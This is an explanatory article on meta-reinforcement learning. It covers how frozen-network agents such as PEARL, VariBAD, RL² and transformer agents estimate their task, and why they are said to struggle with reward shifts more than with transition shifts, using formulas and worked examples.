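# Why black-box meta-reinforcement-learning agents are said to fail under reward shifts and cope with transition shifts

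## Tasks, rewards and transitions in meta-reinforcement learning

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a little experience. A common claim is that agents whose neural networks stay fixed after training fail when a new task changes what earns reward, but cope when it changes how the world responds to their actions. The usual explanation is that a new goal takes the agent to states it never met in training, while new dynamics leave most of its observations much the same.

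The claim depends on separating a task's rewards from its transitions, as the standard formalism, the Markov decision process (MDP), does. Suppose the half-cheetah, a two-legged robot with six joints in the physics simulator MuJoCo, has to run at a set speed. At each time step the robot is in a state $s$ (the positions and velocities of its body parts), takes an action $a$ (the forces it applies at its joints), receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. An MDP consists of the set of states, the set of actions, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. A full specification adds a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$, the length of one episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

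A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode $\tau$ is the discounted sum of its rewards,

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t,$$

and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one MDP. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the gap between the robot's speed and its target. A robot running at 1 m/s earns 0 if the target is 1 m/s and −2 if the target is 3 m/s, although its body, its movements and the ground are the same in both cases.

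In meta-reinforcement learning each such MDP is a task, and tasks come from a task distribution $p(M)$. They could in principle differ in everything. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers usually keep the states and actions common to all tasks and vary only the reward function, the transition function and the starting states. Their survey, which appeared in final form as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025), separates two levels of learning. An inner loop adapts the agent to one task. An outer loop, which runs during meta-training, samples task after task, lets the inner loop work on each, and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that the inner loop does better next time. The quantity it maximises is

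$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=K}^{H-1}G(\tau_k)\right]\right],$$

where $H$ is the number of episodes the agent spends on a task and $K$ the number of opening episodes that do not count, so that it can explore freely. With $K=0$ every step counts from the start. In meta-testing the agent meets new tasks and has to adapt again, while, in the formalisation that Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, propose, the knowledge common to all tasks stays fixed.

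The agent has to infer its task using only its context, which consists of the states, actions, rewards and next states it has collected so far in that task. For example, a robot looking for a hidden goal on a circle has to move around and observe its reward. If the agent were given a description of the task, such as the target speed as an extra input, the problem would be multi-task reinforcement learning, which is easier.

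The informative part of the context depends on what varies between tasks. If tasks differ only in their reward functions, the same action in the same state leads to the same distribution of next states in every task, so only the rewards distinguish the tasks. If tasks differ only in their transition functions, the next states distinguish them, and an agent can sometimes manage without seeing any reward at test time. Beck and colleagues describe a line of work in which agents do this.

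The agent also gathers this evidence itself. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the distribution of the data depends on what the agent has learned, whereas in supervised learning the data form a fixed set. A poor first guess about the task can therefore lead to poor evidence for the next one.

### Acting on a belief about the task

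There is a precise account of how an agent ought to behave when it does not know its task. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, take it as their starting point. The agent begins with a prior $b_0$, a probability distribution over reward and transition functions, and after $t$ steps holds the posterior $b_t=p(R,P\,|\,\tau_{:t})$, its belief given everything observed so far. The pair $(s_t,b_t)$ is a hyper-state. If the policy acts on hyper-states instead of plain states, the unknown task turns into a single known decision problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its reward is an average over the tasks the agent still considers possible, each weighted by the agent's belief in it. With a finite number of tasks this comes to

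$$\sum_{M} b_t(M)\,R_M(s_t,a_t),$$

where $R_M$ is the reward function of task $M$. The probabilities of the next state are averages of the same kind, and the belief moves by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or on the right, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. Going left then has an expected reward of one half. If the agent finds nothing there, its belief that the goal is on the right rises to 1. Because this change in belief is part of the transition, the expected return already includes the value of the information gained by looking. The Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected return in this process, explores only when doing so increases the expected return over the time left.

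Zintgraf and colleagues compare a Bayes-optimal agent with one that uses posterior sampling, a common shortcut, on a small grid with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and from its second episode it does as well as an agent that already knew the goal. The posterior-sampling agent picks one possible goal at random, walks straight to it, updates its belief and picks again. It revisits cells and needs six episodes to reach the same level. However, the exact belief update is often intractable, and planning over beliefs is typically intractable even when the belief is correct, so practical agents learn an approximation of the Bayes-optimal solution during meta-training.

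The optimality is relative to the prior, which in practice is the distribution of training tasks. Bayes' rule updates the belief in a task $M$ by multiplication,

$$b_{t+1}(M)\propto b_t(M)\;p(r_t,s_{t+1}\,|\,s_t,a_t,M),$$

so a task that starts with probability zero keeps probability zero, whatever the agent observes. A perfect Bayesian whose prior covered only speeds up to 1.5 m/s would never come to believe in a target of 3 m/s. A trained network is not a perfect Bayesian and will output some estimate in any case, but the theory does not say that the estimate will be a useful one.

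### Reward shifts and transition shifts

In a reward shift, the test task has a reward function outside those used in meta-training, but the transition function is unchanged. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020) created reward shifts for two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the four-legged ant. In the harder half-cheetah version, the robot trained on target speeds between 0 and 1.5 m/s and then had to hold speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s; in the easier version, training speeds went up to 2.5 m/s. The ant trained on running directions from three quarters of a circle and then had to run in directions from the remaining quarter.

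In a transition shift, the transition function lies outside those used in meta-training and the reward function is unchanged. Mendonca and colleagues produced one by reversing joints, so that a command to bend a joint extends it. Each half-cheetah training task reversed three of the first five joints, and each test task reversed the sixth and two others. The robot trained on all ten combinations of three joints from the first five, so more training of the same kind would never have produced a test task. A second example comes from *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where the test disables a joint that was never disabled in training.

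Both definitions concern functions, not the rewards an agent receives. A robot with a reversed joint will probably earn less at first, because its old movements now take it to different states, but the reward function is the same. Some experiments fit neither definition. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) moved agents from the half-cheetah to the ant, which changes the states and actions as well as the transitions, so a failure there is hard to attribute to any one of these changes.

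A task can be unseen in training without being out-of-distribution (OOD). Mendonca and colleagues trained the half-cheetah on 100 target speeds, and any other speed in the same range is new to the robot even though training could have sampled it. Xiong and colleagues call a task OOD if $p_{\text{train}}(M)=0$ and $p_{\text{test}}(M)>0$. For a continuous quantity such as speed, $p$ has to be a probability density, since any exact value has probability zero. The distinction depends on the support of the training distribution, which is the set of tasks that meta-training could have sampled. *Adaptive Policy Backbone via Shared Network* (2025) gives a looser condition as an example, that the support of the test distribution is not contained in that of the training distribution. A test set that meets this condition may still include many familiar tasks, so an average score over it is a weaker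 measure of performance on unfamiliar tasks than it appears to be.

OOD tasks also differ in whether they require interpolation, where the test task lies in a gap between training tasks, or extrapolation, where it lies beyond their outer limits. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that scores on OOD tasks came relatively close to in-distribution scores where some of the varied factors fell between training values, as in its speed tasks, and dropped further where the test required extrapolation. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of tasks differed in what varied as well as in how far it varied. There is a theoretical reason to expect a similar pattern. As *Hereditary Geometric Meta-RL* (2026) sets out, if an agent makes similar estimates for similar tasks, and its policy changes only gradually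 as the estimate changes, then what it learned on a training task carries over to neighbouring tasks.

Whether a test task counts as a neighbour of the training tasks depends on how the tasks are described. Mendonca and colleagues class the ant's missing quarter of directions as extrapolation. Measured as an angle, the quarter is a gap with trained directions on both sides, and the hardest test directions are in its middle. Measured as a pair of coordinates, the same directions lie outside the region that the training directions span. Target speeds raise a similar problem. Xiong and colleagues divided the half-cheetah's speeds into six bands from −3 to 3 m/s, where a negative speed means running backwards. The band from 0 to 1 has a neighbour on either side, but the one below 0 requires a different gait.

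Habits an agent has already learned can still help on some OOD tasks. Beck and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to search for goals along the edge of a semicircle. On a larger semicircle, this habit is no longer optimal but still speeds up the search. If the goals move to the opposite semicircle, the habit may be harmful.

### Three families of method

Beck and colleagues divide methods for fast adaptation by how much structure the designer builds into the inner loop. Gradient-based methods, which they call parameterised policy gradient methods, build in an existing learning algorithm. The best known, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), meta-trains a policy's starting weights so that one or a few gradient steps (small weight changes that raise the estimated return) on data from a new task produce a good policy for it. Because those steps are ordinary reinforcement learning, MAML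 can in principle keep improving on a task unlike any in training, though it generally needs several episodes of data to do so.

Black-box methods impose almost no structure on how an agent adapts. A network, often a recurrent one that carries a memory from step to step, takes in the agent's history, and its output determines the next action. Any adaptation happens within this computation. Task-inference methods, such as PEARL and VariBAD, often use the same kind of network but train it to estimate which task the agent is in, and the policy acts on that estimate.

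The division reflects a trade-off between specialising in the training tasks and generalising beyond them. In an example from Beck and colleagues, a robot cook with a black-box inner loop may learn never to touch a hot surface more than once, while a gradient-based one may burn itself several times before it estimates the gradient well. But the black-box cook is unlikely to learn to use a stove if it never saw one in training. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, also concludes that black-box methods need less data to adapt but do poorly on out-of-distribution tasks. However, a single gradient step can make a policy worse, and any kind of meta-learning can backfire if the test tasks differ enough from the training tasks.

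The families overlap. Beck and colleagues say that task-inference methods can count as a subset of black-box methods, and that some writers group both as "context-based" methods. Hoppmann and Scholz instead use two classes, gradient-based and memory-based.

"Black-box" is used broadly here to mean any agent that adapts by running a trained network on its experience with the weights frozen. This includes PEARL and VariBAD as well as the recurrent agents. PEARL and VariBAD differ from the recurrent agents mostly in their meta-training objectives, which are not used at test time. VariBAD, for instance, trains its encoder by having a second network, the decoder, predict states and rewards from the encoder's output. At test time it discards the decoder and runs only the encoder and the policy, without any gradient step.

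The claim is about this shared feature. Xiong and colleagues group RL² (a recurrent agent), PEARL and VariBAD together because all three keep both the encoder and the policy fixed in a new task. They conclude that, for RL² and VariBAD, nothing guarantees that the fixed network can encode an out-of-distribution task or that the fixed policy will respond correctly to the encoding, even with unlimited data.

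An agent is classed as black-box by how it adapts, not by whether it has a task latent, the vector that summarises its estimate of the task. The method of Mendonca and colleagues feeds such a vector to the policy, but it is not black-box because it finds the vector by gradient descent on data from the new task. A recurrent agent also stops being black-box if its weights are trained further on the test task.

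## How PEARL and VariBAD estimate the task

PEARL and VariBAD keep their weights fixed in a new task, so they can learn about it only through the context encoder, the network that turns the context into an estimate of the task. How the encoder handles an unfamiliar task depends on the data and loss used to train it.

### PEARL

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL ("probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL") to reduce the experience that meta-training needs. Most earlier methods learned only from data that the current policy had just collected. PEARL is off-policy, which means that it stores old experience in a replay buffer for each training task and learns from it repeatedly. On six families of simulated locomotion tasks, it needed 20 to 100 times fewer samples than the methods it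 was compared with.

In a new task the agent adapts between episodes:

1. At the start the context is empty, so the agent draws a task latent $z$ from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1 in every dimension).
2. The policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ takes $z$ as an extra input and acts on the same $z$ for a whole episode.
3. The agent adds the episode's transitions to the context. Each transition $c_n=(s_n,a_n,r_n,s'_n)$ passes through the encoder separately, and the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over $z$, called a factor.
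4. The agent multiplies the factors into a posterior, draws a new $z$ from it and starts the next episode.

With $N$ transitions in the context, the posterior is

$$q_\phi(z\,|\,c_{1:N})\;\propto\;\prod_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}\!\left(z;\;\mu_\phi(c_n),\,\sigma^2_\phi(c_n)\right),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights. A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so the encoder ignores the order of events. Rakelly and colleagues argue that nothing is lost by this, because an unordered collection of transitions is enough to identify an MDP. If the half-cheetah runs at 1 m/s and earns −2, the target speed is either 3 m/s or −1 m/s, whether this happened on the first step or the fiftieth.

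The procedure is a learned version of posterior sampling, and it wastes time on wrong guesses in the same way. When the half-cheetah had to learn whether to run forwards or backwards, Zintgraf and colleagues observed PEARL running the wrong way for up to two episodes because it had drawn the wrong latent. But the random draw also helps the agent explore. Rakelly and colleagues tested a version that outputs a single value of $z$ instead of a distribution, on a task where a point robot earns reward only close to a hidden goal. That version failed because its only randomness was in its individual actions, so it never followed one guess for long enough to test it. The standard version began to adapt after about five episodes.

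For the policy, PEARL uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that trains two kinds of network. The critic $Q(s,a,z)$ estimates the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, given the latent. The actor, which is the policy, learns to prefer actions that the critic rates highly while keeping some randomness. The critic's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(Q(s,a,z)-\big(r+\bar V(s',\bar z)\big)\Big)^2\right],\qquad z\sim q_\phi(z|c).$$

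Here $\bar V$ is a second estimate of the value of the next state, and the bars mark quantities that this loss does not adjust. (The paper's formula leaves out the discount factor.) The critic's loss also trains the encoder, since its gradient flows back through the sampled $z$. The encoder's full loss adds a penalty and sums over the training tasks $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}}=\sum_i\left[\mathcal{L}^{\,i}_{\text{critic}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q_\phi(z|c^i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)\right].$$

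The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The KL term penalises the posterior for moving away from the standard Gaussian, which limits how much information $z$ can carry about the context. This is meant to reduce overfitting to the training tasks.

Rakelly and colleagues found that training PEARL's encoder on the critic's loss worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards or to maximise the actor's returns. The encoder therefore learns to distinguish tasks only as far as this helps the critic predict value.

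Each training step uses two batches of data. The actor and critic learn from transitions drawn from the whole replay buffer. The encoder's context comes only from the most recent data, which the agent collects afresh every 1,000 training steps, because the context at test time will come from the agent's current policy, while much of the buffer comes from older policies that behaved differently. Drawing the context from the whole buffer significantly reduced performance. Using the same whole-buffer batch for the context and the actor-critic updates recovered part of the lost performance, perhaps because the correlation between the context and the training data made learning easier.

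Zhang, Qian and Liu (2024), in *Memory Sequence Length of Data Sampling Impacts the Adaptation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar sensitivity. They trained PEARL on either its entire history or only recent data, then tested it on a task where the simulated ant looks for a goal on a semicircle. In their example, the agent trained on recent data reached the goal in all five episodes, while the agent trained on its entire history did not find it. An off-policy version of VariBAD found the goal within two episodes with either kind of training. This comparison is less direct than Rakelly and colleagues', because it changes the policy's training data as well as the encoder's. But both results concern test tasks from the training distribution, and they suggest that PEARL can adapt badly merely because its training contexts came from different behaviour than its test contexts.

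### Why PEARL's posterior always narrows

Multiplying two Gaussians gives another Gaussian. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is the sum of the two precisions, and its mean is an average weighted by precision:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\left(\frac{\mu_1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{\mu_2}{\sigma_2^2}\right).$$

In an invented example with a one-dimensional latent, two transitions from a familiar task produce factors with means 0.8 and 1.2, each with variance 0.5. Each factor has precision 2, so their product has precision 4, variance 0.25 and mean 1.0. If two transitions from an unfamiliar task produce factors with means −1 and 3, again with variance 0.5, the product also has variance 0.25 and mean 1.0. The posterior is equally narrow even though these factors contradict each other, because its variance does not depend on their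 means. After an episode of 200 such transitions, the variance would be 0.0025, and the agent would draw nearly the same latent every time.

The encoder could in principle mark a transition as uninformative by giving its factor a large variance. A factor with variance 100 adds a precision of only 0.01. But every factor has positive precision, so even this one makes the product slightly narrower. Training also does not optimize the encoder to output large variances for unfamiliar transitions, because the loss covers only transitions from the training tasks.

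In exact Bayesian inference with Gaussian noise of known variance, the posterior also narrows regardless of the values observed, so steady narrowing is not a fault in itself. But exact inference computes the mean from the data using an explicit model, while PEARL's means come from a network that training has constrained only on familiar transitions. When transitions are unfamiliar, PEARL's posterior can therefore settle with high confidence on an arbitrary latent.

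### VariBAD

VariBAD updates its estimate after every step instead of every episode, and its policy receives the whole belief instead of one sample. At each step, a recurrent encoder combines the latest action, reward and state with its memory of earlier steps and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over a task latent $m$. This Gaussian, $q_\phi(m|\tau_{:t})$, is the agent's approximate belief about its task. In the half-cheetah experiments of Zintgraf and colleagues, the memory held 128 numbers and the latent had five dimensions, so the policy received the belief as ten numbers, five means and five variances, along with the state.

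The latent $m$ gets its meaning only from the decoder, which predicts the reward and the next state from $m$, a state and an action. Because one decoder serves all the training tasks, it can predict well in each of them only if $m$ indicates the current task. Training the two networks together therefore makes the latent encode information about the task.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model assigns to whole trajectories, $\log p_\theta(\tau)=\log\int p_\theta(\tau|m)\,p(m)\,dm$, where $\theta$ stands for the decoder's weights. The integral runs over every possible latent and is intractable. Zintgraf and colleagues instead maximise a quantity that can never exceed it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

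$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m|\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+}|m)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(m|\tau_{:t})\,\|\,p(m)\big)\;\le\;\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+}),$$

where $H^+$ is the total number of steps the agent spends in the task. To derive it, one multiplies and divides by $q_\phi$ inside the integral and then moves the logarithm inside the expectation, which by Jensen's inequality can only lower the value. The shortfall is exactly

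$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(m|\tau_{:t})\,\|\,p_\theta(m|\tau_{:H^+})\big),$$

the divergence between the encoder's output and the model's true posterior given the full trajectory. Raising the bound therefore improves the decoder's predictions, pulls the encoder towards that posterior, or does both.

The first term of the ELBO measures prediction. Apart from a term for the starting state, it expands into

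$$\sum_{i}\Big[\log p_\theta(s_{i+1}|s_i,a_i,m)+\log p_\theta(r_{i+1}|s_i,a_i,s_{i+1},m)\Big].$$

The encoder has received only the first $t$ steps, but the sum covers the whole trajectory, including later steps, which are available during meta-training. After ten steps, the belief should already help the decoder predict the reward on step 150.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared decoders that predicted the past, the future or both on the grid with a hidden goal. When the decoder predicted only the past, the agent assigned a low probability of reward to every cell until it found the goal. That prediction is correct for the cells it has visited, and the loss doesn't include the others. When the decoder predicted only the future, it wrongly predicted rewards in cells the agent had already searched. The agent's beliefs were sensible when the decoder predicted both.

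In the second term, $p(m)$ is the prior, for which VariBAD uses its previous belief, $q_\phi(m|\tau_{:t-1})$, starting from a standard Gaussian. This imitates Bayes' rule, in which the posterior from one step is the prior for the next. It departs from the strict bound, but it worked better than a fixed prior. With a fixed prior, the penalty kept pulling the belief back towards the standard Gaussian, so the variance on the grid rose after the agent had found the goal, when it should have fallen to almost zero.

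The policy trains on the agent's returns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that uses only newly collected data. The returns could also train the encoder, but Zintgraf and colleagues found this slow and mostly unnecessary, so they trained the encoder with the ELBO alone in their experiments.

The MuJoCo experiments also left out the part of the decoder that predicts transitions, even for Walker, a family of tasks in which a two-legged robot's physical parameters vary, because the version that predicted only rewards scored better. In the expansion above, the reward term takes the next state $s_{i+1}$ as an input. If all tasks share one reward function, a decoder with that input can predict the reward without knowing which task it is in, so the loss does little to train the encoder to record the dynamics. The better score of this version suggests that an agent may do well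 on Walker without an accurate estimate of the robot's physical parameters.

VariBAD discards its decoder at test time, but Zintgraf and colleagues point out that it could be useful then, since large prediction errors might indicate that the agent is outside its training distribution. On such tasks, they expected the belief update to be wrong and the policy to be unable to interpret a belief unlike those in training. They suggested training the networks further.

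### Fitted networks in place of Bayes' rule

PEARL and VariBAD both use amortised inference. Ordinary variational inference runs a new optimisation for each data set to find the Gaussian closest to its posterior. Amortised inference instead trains a network in advance to map any data set to a Gaussian, so each later estimate takes only one pass through the network. These estimates are less reliable on unfamiliar data, because a pass through the network does not check candidate Gaussians against the new observations as a new optimisation would.

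At test time, PEARL and VariBAD each run a network trained to imitate Bayesian updating; neither performs the updating itself. VariBAD's loss is averaged over the trajectories that its own policy produced in the training tasks, so it is the same for two encoders that agree on those trajectories, even if only one of them would be right on others. PEARL imitates Bayesian updating more loosely, because the loss that trains its encoder contains no likelihood. Rakelly and colleagues say that the latent may represent the task itself, the optimal behaviour or the value function, depending on the loss, and they chose a value-based loss.

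Even on the training distribution, VariBAD only approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour. On the small grid, Zintgraf and colleagues found that 4 of 20 training runs learned the exact Bayes-optimal strategy and the others came very close. The beliefs generally put slightly too much probability on the possible goal cells. The approximation is still good enough for rapid adaptation. When the half-cheetah had to discover which way to run, the mean and variance of its belief shifted within a few steps. Across the MuJoCo tasks, VariBAD adapted during the first episode, whereas PEARL started to perform well in the third.

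| | PEARL | VariBAD |
|---|---|---|
| What the encoder reads | Single transitions, in any order | The sequence of states, actions and rewards |
| What trains the encoder | The critic's error and a KL penalty | The decoder's prediction error and a KL penalty |
| What the policy receives | One latent drawn from the posterior | The mean and variance of the belief |
| When the estimate changes | After each episode | After each step |
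| What the encoder never trained to do | Support predictions of rewards or next states | Support predictions of next states (in the MuJoCo experiments) |

The difference in reading order may matter less than it appears to. Zintgraf and colleagues call PEARL's treatment of transitions as independent restrictive, but when Rakelly and colleagues gave PEARL a recurrent encoder, it performed about as well as before and took longer to train. Both encoders were trained only on contexts from training tasks, so the best output was always an estimate that suited one of those tasks, and neither encoder was trained to indicate that none of them fits.

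### GLiBRL: exact updates on learned features

An agent can avoid a fitted encoder if its model of the task is simple enough for Bayes' rule to have an exact solution. You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, take this route with a method called GLiBRL. One of their motives is an objection to PEARL's product of factors. By Bayes' rule, and for transitions that are independent given the task, the posterior after $N$ transitions is

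$$p(z|c_{1:N})\;\propto\;p(z)^{1-N}\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(z|c_n).$$

The correction in front is necessary because each single-transition posterior $p(z|c_n)$ already includes the prior, so multiplying $N$ of them counts the prior $N$ times. PEARL's product has no such correction. It can be right only if each factor equals $p(z)^{1/N-1}\,p(z|c_n)$, which changes as the context grows. The encoder can't adjust for this because it reads one transition at a time and has no information about $N$.

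The size of the error depends on the context length for which the factors are correct. Suppose the prior has precision 1 and each transition adds 2. The correct total after $N$ transitions is $2N+1$, so each factor should have precision $2+1/N$: 3 for one transition, 2.1 for ten and 2.005 for two hundred. After two hundred transitions, an encoder that always outputs 2 reaches 400, which is trivially below the correct 401. One that always outputs 3 reaches 600 and is clearly overconfident. The objection also assumes that PEARL's factors are meant to be Bayesian posteriors. You and Kurniawati count PEARL among the methods that maximise the likelihood of the data, although it trains its encoder on the critic's loss.

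GLiBRL assumes that rewards and next states are linear functions of learned features, plus Gaussian noise. For the reward, a neural network turns each transition into a list of features, and the predicted reward is the sum of the features multiplied by weights $w$. All tasks share the feature network, and each task has its own $w$. With a suitable prior (a Normal-Wishart distribution), the posterior over both $w$ and the size of the noise has an exact formula. If the rows of $C$ hold the features of $N$ transitions and $r$ holds their rewards, the update from prior (subscript 0) to posterior (subscript $N$) is

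$$\Lambda_N=\Lambda_0+C^{\top}C,\qquad w_N=\Lambda_N^{-1}\left(C^{\top}r+\Lambda_0w_0\right),$$

$$\Omega_N=\Omega_0+r^{\top}r+w_0^{\top}\Lambda_0w_0-w_N^{\top}\Lambda_Nw_N,\qquad \nu_N=\nu_0+N.$$

Here $w_N$ is the estimate of the weights, $\Lambda_N$ measures how much evidence supports it, and $\Omega_N/\nu_N$ is roughly the estimated variance of the noise. The update for transitions has the same form. Like PEARL's product, the result does not depend on the order of the data. The likelihood also has an exact formula, so GLiBRL trains its feature networks on it directly, without an ELBO.

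Because GLiBRL infers the noise, its belief can widen when observations conflict, which PEARL's product cannot do. With a single feature that always equals 1, and with $w_0=0$, $\Lambda_0=1$, $\Omega_0=1$ and $\nu_0=2$, rewards of 1 and 1 give $w_N=2/3$ and a noise variance of about 0.4. Rewards of −2 and 4 give the same $w_N$ but a noise variance of about 4.9. The variance of the belief about $w$ is roughly the noise variance divided by $\Lambda_N$, and $\Lambda_N=3$ for both pairs of rewards. This variance starts at 0.5, then falls to 0.14 after the first pair or rises to 1.6 after the second.

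However, this signal does not reach GLiBRL's policy. It receives a representation built only from the estimated weights, which would be identical in the two cases. You and Kurniawati report that training became highly unstable when they fed the covariances to the policy. The updates are also exact only within the linear model. The feature networks stay frozen at test time, so if their features do not suit a new task, the agent computes an exact posterior for the wrong model.

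You and Kurniawati evaluated GLiBRL on two benchmarks. On three MuJoCo families (half-cheetah direction, ant direction and half-cheetah speed), it scored up to 1.8 times as high as PEARL, with both methods using SAC and a million training steps. It also matched or beat VariBAD and two other agents, scoring up to 1.5 times as high, although they had ten times as many steps. This second comparison is harder to interpret because the other agents used PPO, which generally needs more data than SAC. You and Kurniawati say that such agents are hard to combine with SAC, citing an experiment on PEARL. But in that experiment the recurrent encoder did about as well as PEARL's own, and the steep drop in performance came from training the actor and critic on whole trajectories instead of unordered transitions. Off-policy versions of VariBAD also exist, including the one Zhang and colleagues tested.

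The second benchmark was Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects. Its ML10 and ML45 versions have 10 and 45 types of training task, and each has five other types for testing. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate on both versions, though not on every test task. When You and Kurniawati ranked seven methods on each test task and averaged the ranks, MAML, which adapts by gradient steps, came slightly ahead of GLiBRL on ML10 (2.25 against 2.50) and slightly behind it on ML45 (2.48 against 2.32). VariBAD averaged 3.94 on ML10 and 3.83 on ML45.

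Some MuJoCo test tasks may have been unseen in training, but none were out of distribution (OOD). The direction families contain only two tasks, forwards and backwards, and the test speeds came from the same distribution as the training speeds. The Meta-World test tasks, such as closing a door or opening a drawer, were OOD because meta-training could not have sampled them. But a new type of task in Meta-World changes both the rewards and the transitions, so we can't tell from GLiBRL's scores which change does more harm.

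The original locomotion results for PEARL and VariBAD, like GLiBRL's MuJoCo results, come from test tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. Rakelly and colleagues trained PEARL on 100 half-cheetah speeds and tested it on 30 others. For Walker, they used 40 sets of physical parameters for training and 10 for testing. Zintgraf and colleagues took VariBAD's MuJoCo tasks from the same collection. High scores on these tasks show that a fitted encoder can identify new tasks of a familiar kind, but they are not evidence about reward shifts or transition shifts.

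## Recurrent and transformer agents outside their training tasks

PEARL and VariBAD each train a separate network to estimate the task. Many other agents have no such network, so any estimate of the task exists only in the activations of the network that chooses actions. Some part of that network still has to estimate the task, as a context encoder does, so the argument about reward shifts should apply to these agents too. Their results on unfamiliar tasks are more mixed than the argument implies, partly because many tests change several things at once.

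### RL²

RL², which two research groups proposed concurrently in 2016, is the simplest of these agents. At each step, a recurrent network takes in the current state with the previous action and reward. It combines them with its memory, the hidden state $h$:

$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},\,s_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(a\,|\,h_t).$$

The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new task begins, so the agent can use what it learned in the first episode during the second. In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights $\theta$ to maximise the total return over all the episodes in a task, and at test time only the hidden state changes.

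In RL², the recurrent network is both context encoder and policy, and its hidden state takes the place of the task latent. If the half-cheetah runs at 1 m/s and earns a reward of −2, the hidden state has to change so that the robot runs faster or turns round, but no loss requires it to contain the target speed. VariBAD's decoder adds such a requirement. RL² learns to distinguish two tasks only if the difference affects its returns.

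According to *RL3* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023), agents like RL² do badly over long periods and on unfamiliar tasks because sequence models cannot handle unlimited amounts of experience and lack general-purpose components such as value functions. An ordinary Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action in each state, will find the best policy in any small MDP if it tries every action often enough. RL² learns how to update its hidden state from its training tasks, so its updates may not work on other tasks.

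### Transformers trained by reinforcement learning

A transformer can look back at earlier steps directly instead of compressing them into a hidden state. Melo (2022), in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, introduced an agent of this kind called TrMRL. It turns each step (state, action, reward and a marker for the end of an episode) into a vector, and self-attention combines these vectors. For the current step $t$ the network computes a query $q_t$, and for each step $n$ so far it computes a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$. The output is

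$$\mu_t=\sum_{n\le t}\alpha_{t,n}\,v_n,\qquad \alpha_{t,n}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_n/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $\alpha$ are positive and add up to 1. If two steps have weights of 1/4 and 3/4 and values of 1 and 3, the output is 2.5.

Melo treats $\mu_t$ as a representation of the task, so the attention layers serve as the context encoder. Like $\mu_t$, the mean of PEARL's posterior is a weighted average of what a network extracts from single transitions. The precision PEARL gives each transition doesn't depend on what the agent is currently doing, whereas TrMRL's weights also depend on the current step. Melo argues that this lets a frozen network adapt quickly. On half-cheetah speeds from the training range, TrMRL reached its best performance in only about 20 steps.

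Melo also proves that each attention layer computes a "consensus" of the agent's memories, roughly the vector with the highest average similarity to them. The theorem does not establish that this consensus identifies the task. If the network encodes every transition from an unfamiliar task with the same error, the consensus will contain that error too.

Melo trained TrMRL on half-cheetah target speeds from 0 to 3 m/s and tested it on 20 speeds from 3 to 4 m/s. Only the reward function changed, and the test required extrapolation. TrMRL outscored RL², PEARL, VariBAD and MAML by a clear margin. PEARL did poorly, although it had been the best method on ordinary locomotion tasks, and VariBAD's scores were unstable from one episode to the next. Melo suggests that the encoders of PEARL and VariBAD do not produce useful latents for out-of-distribution tasks, an explanation based on the agents' returns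 rather than on measurements of the latents.

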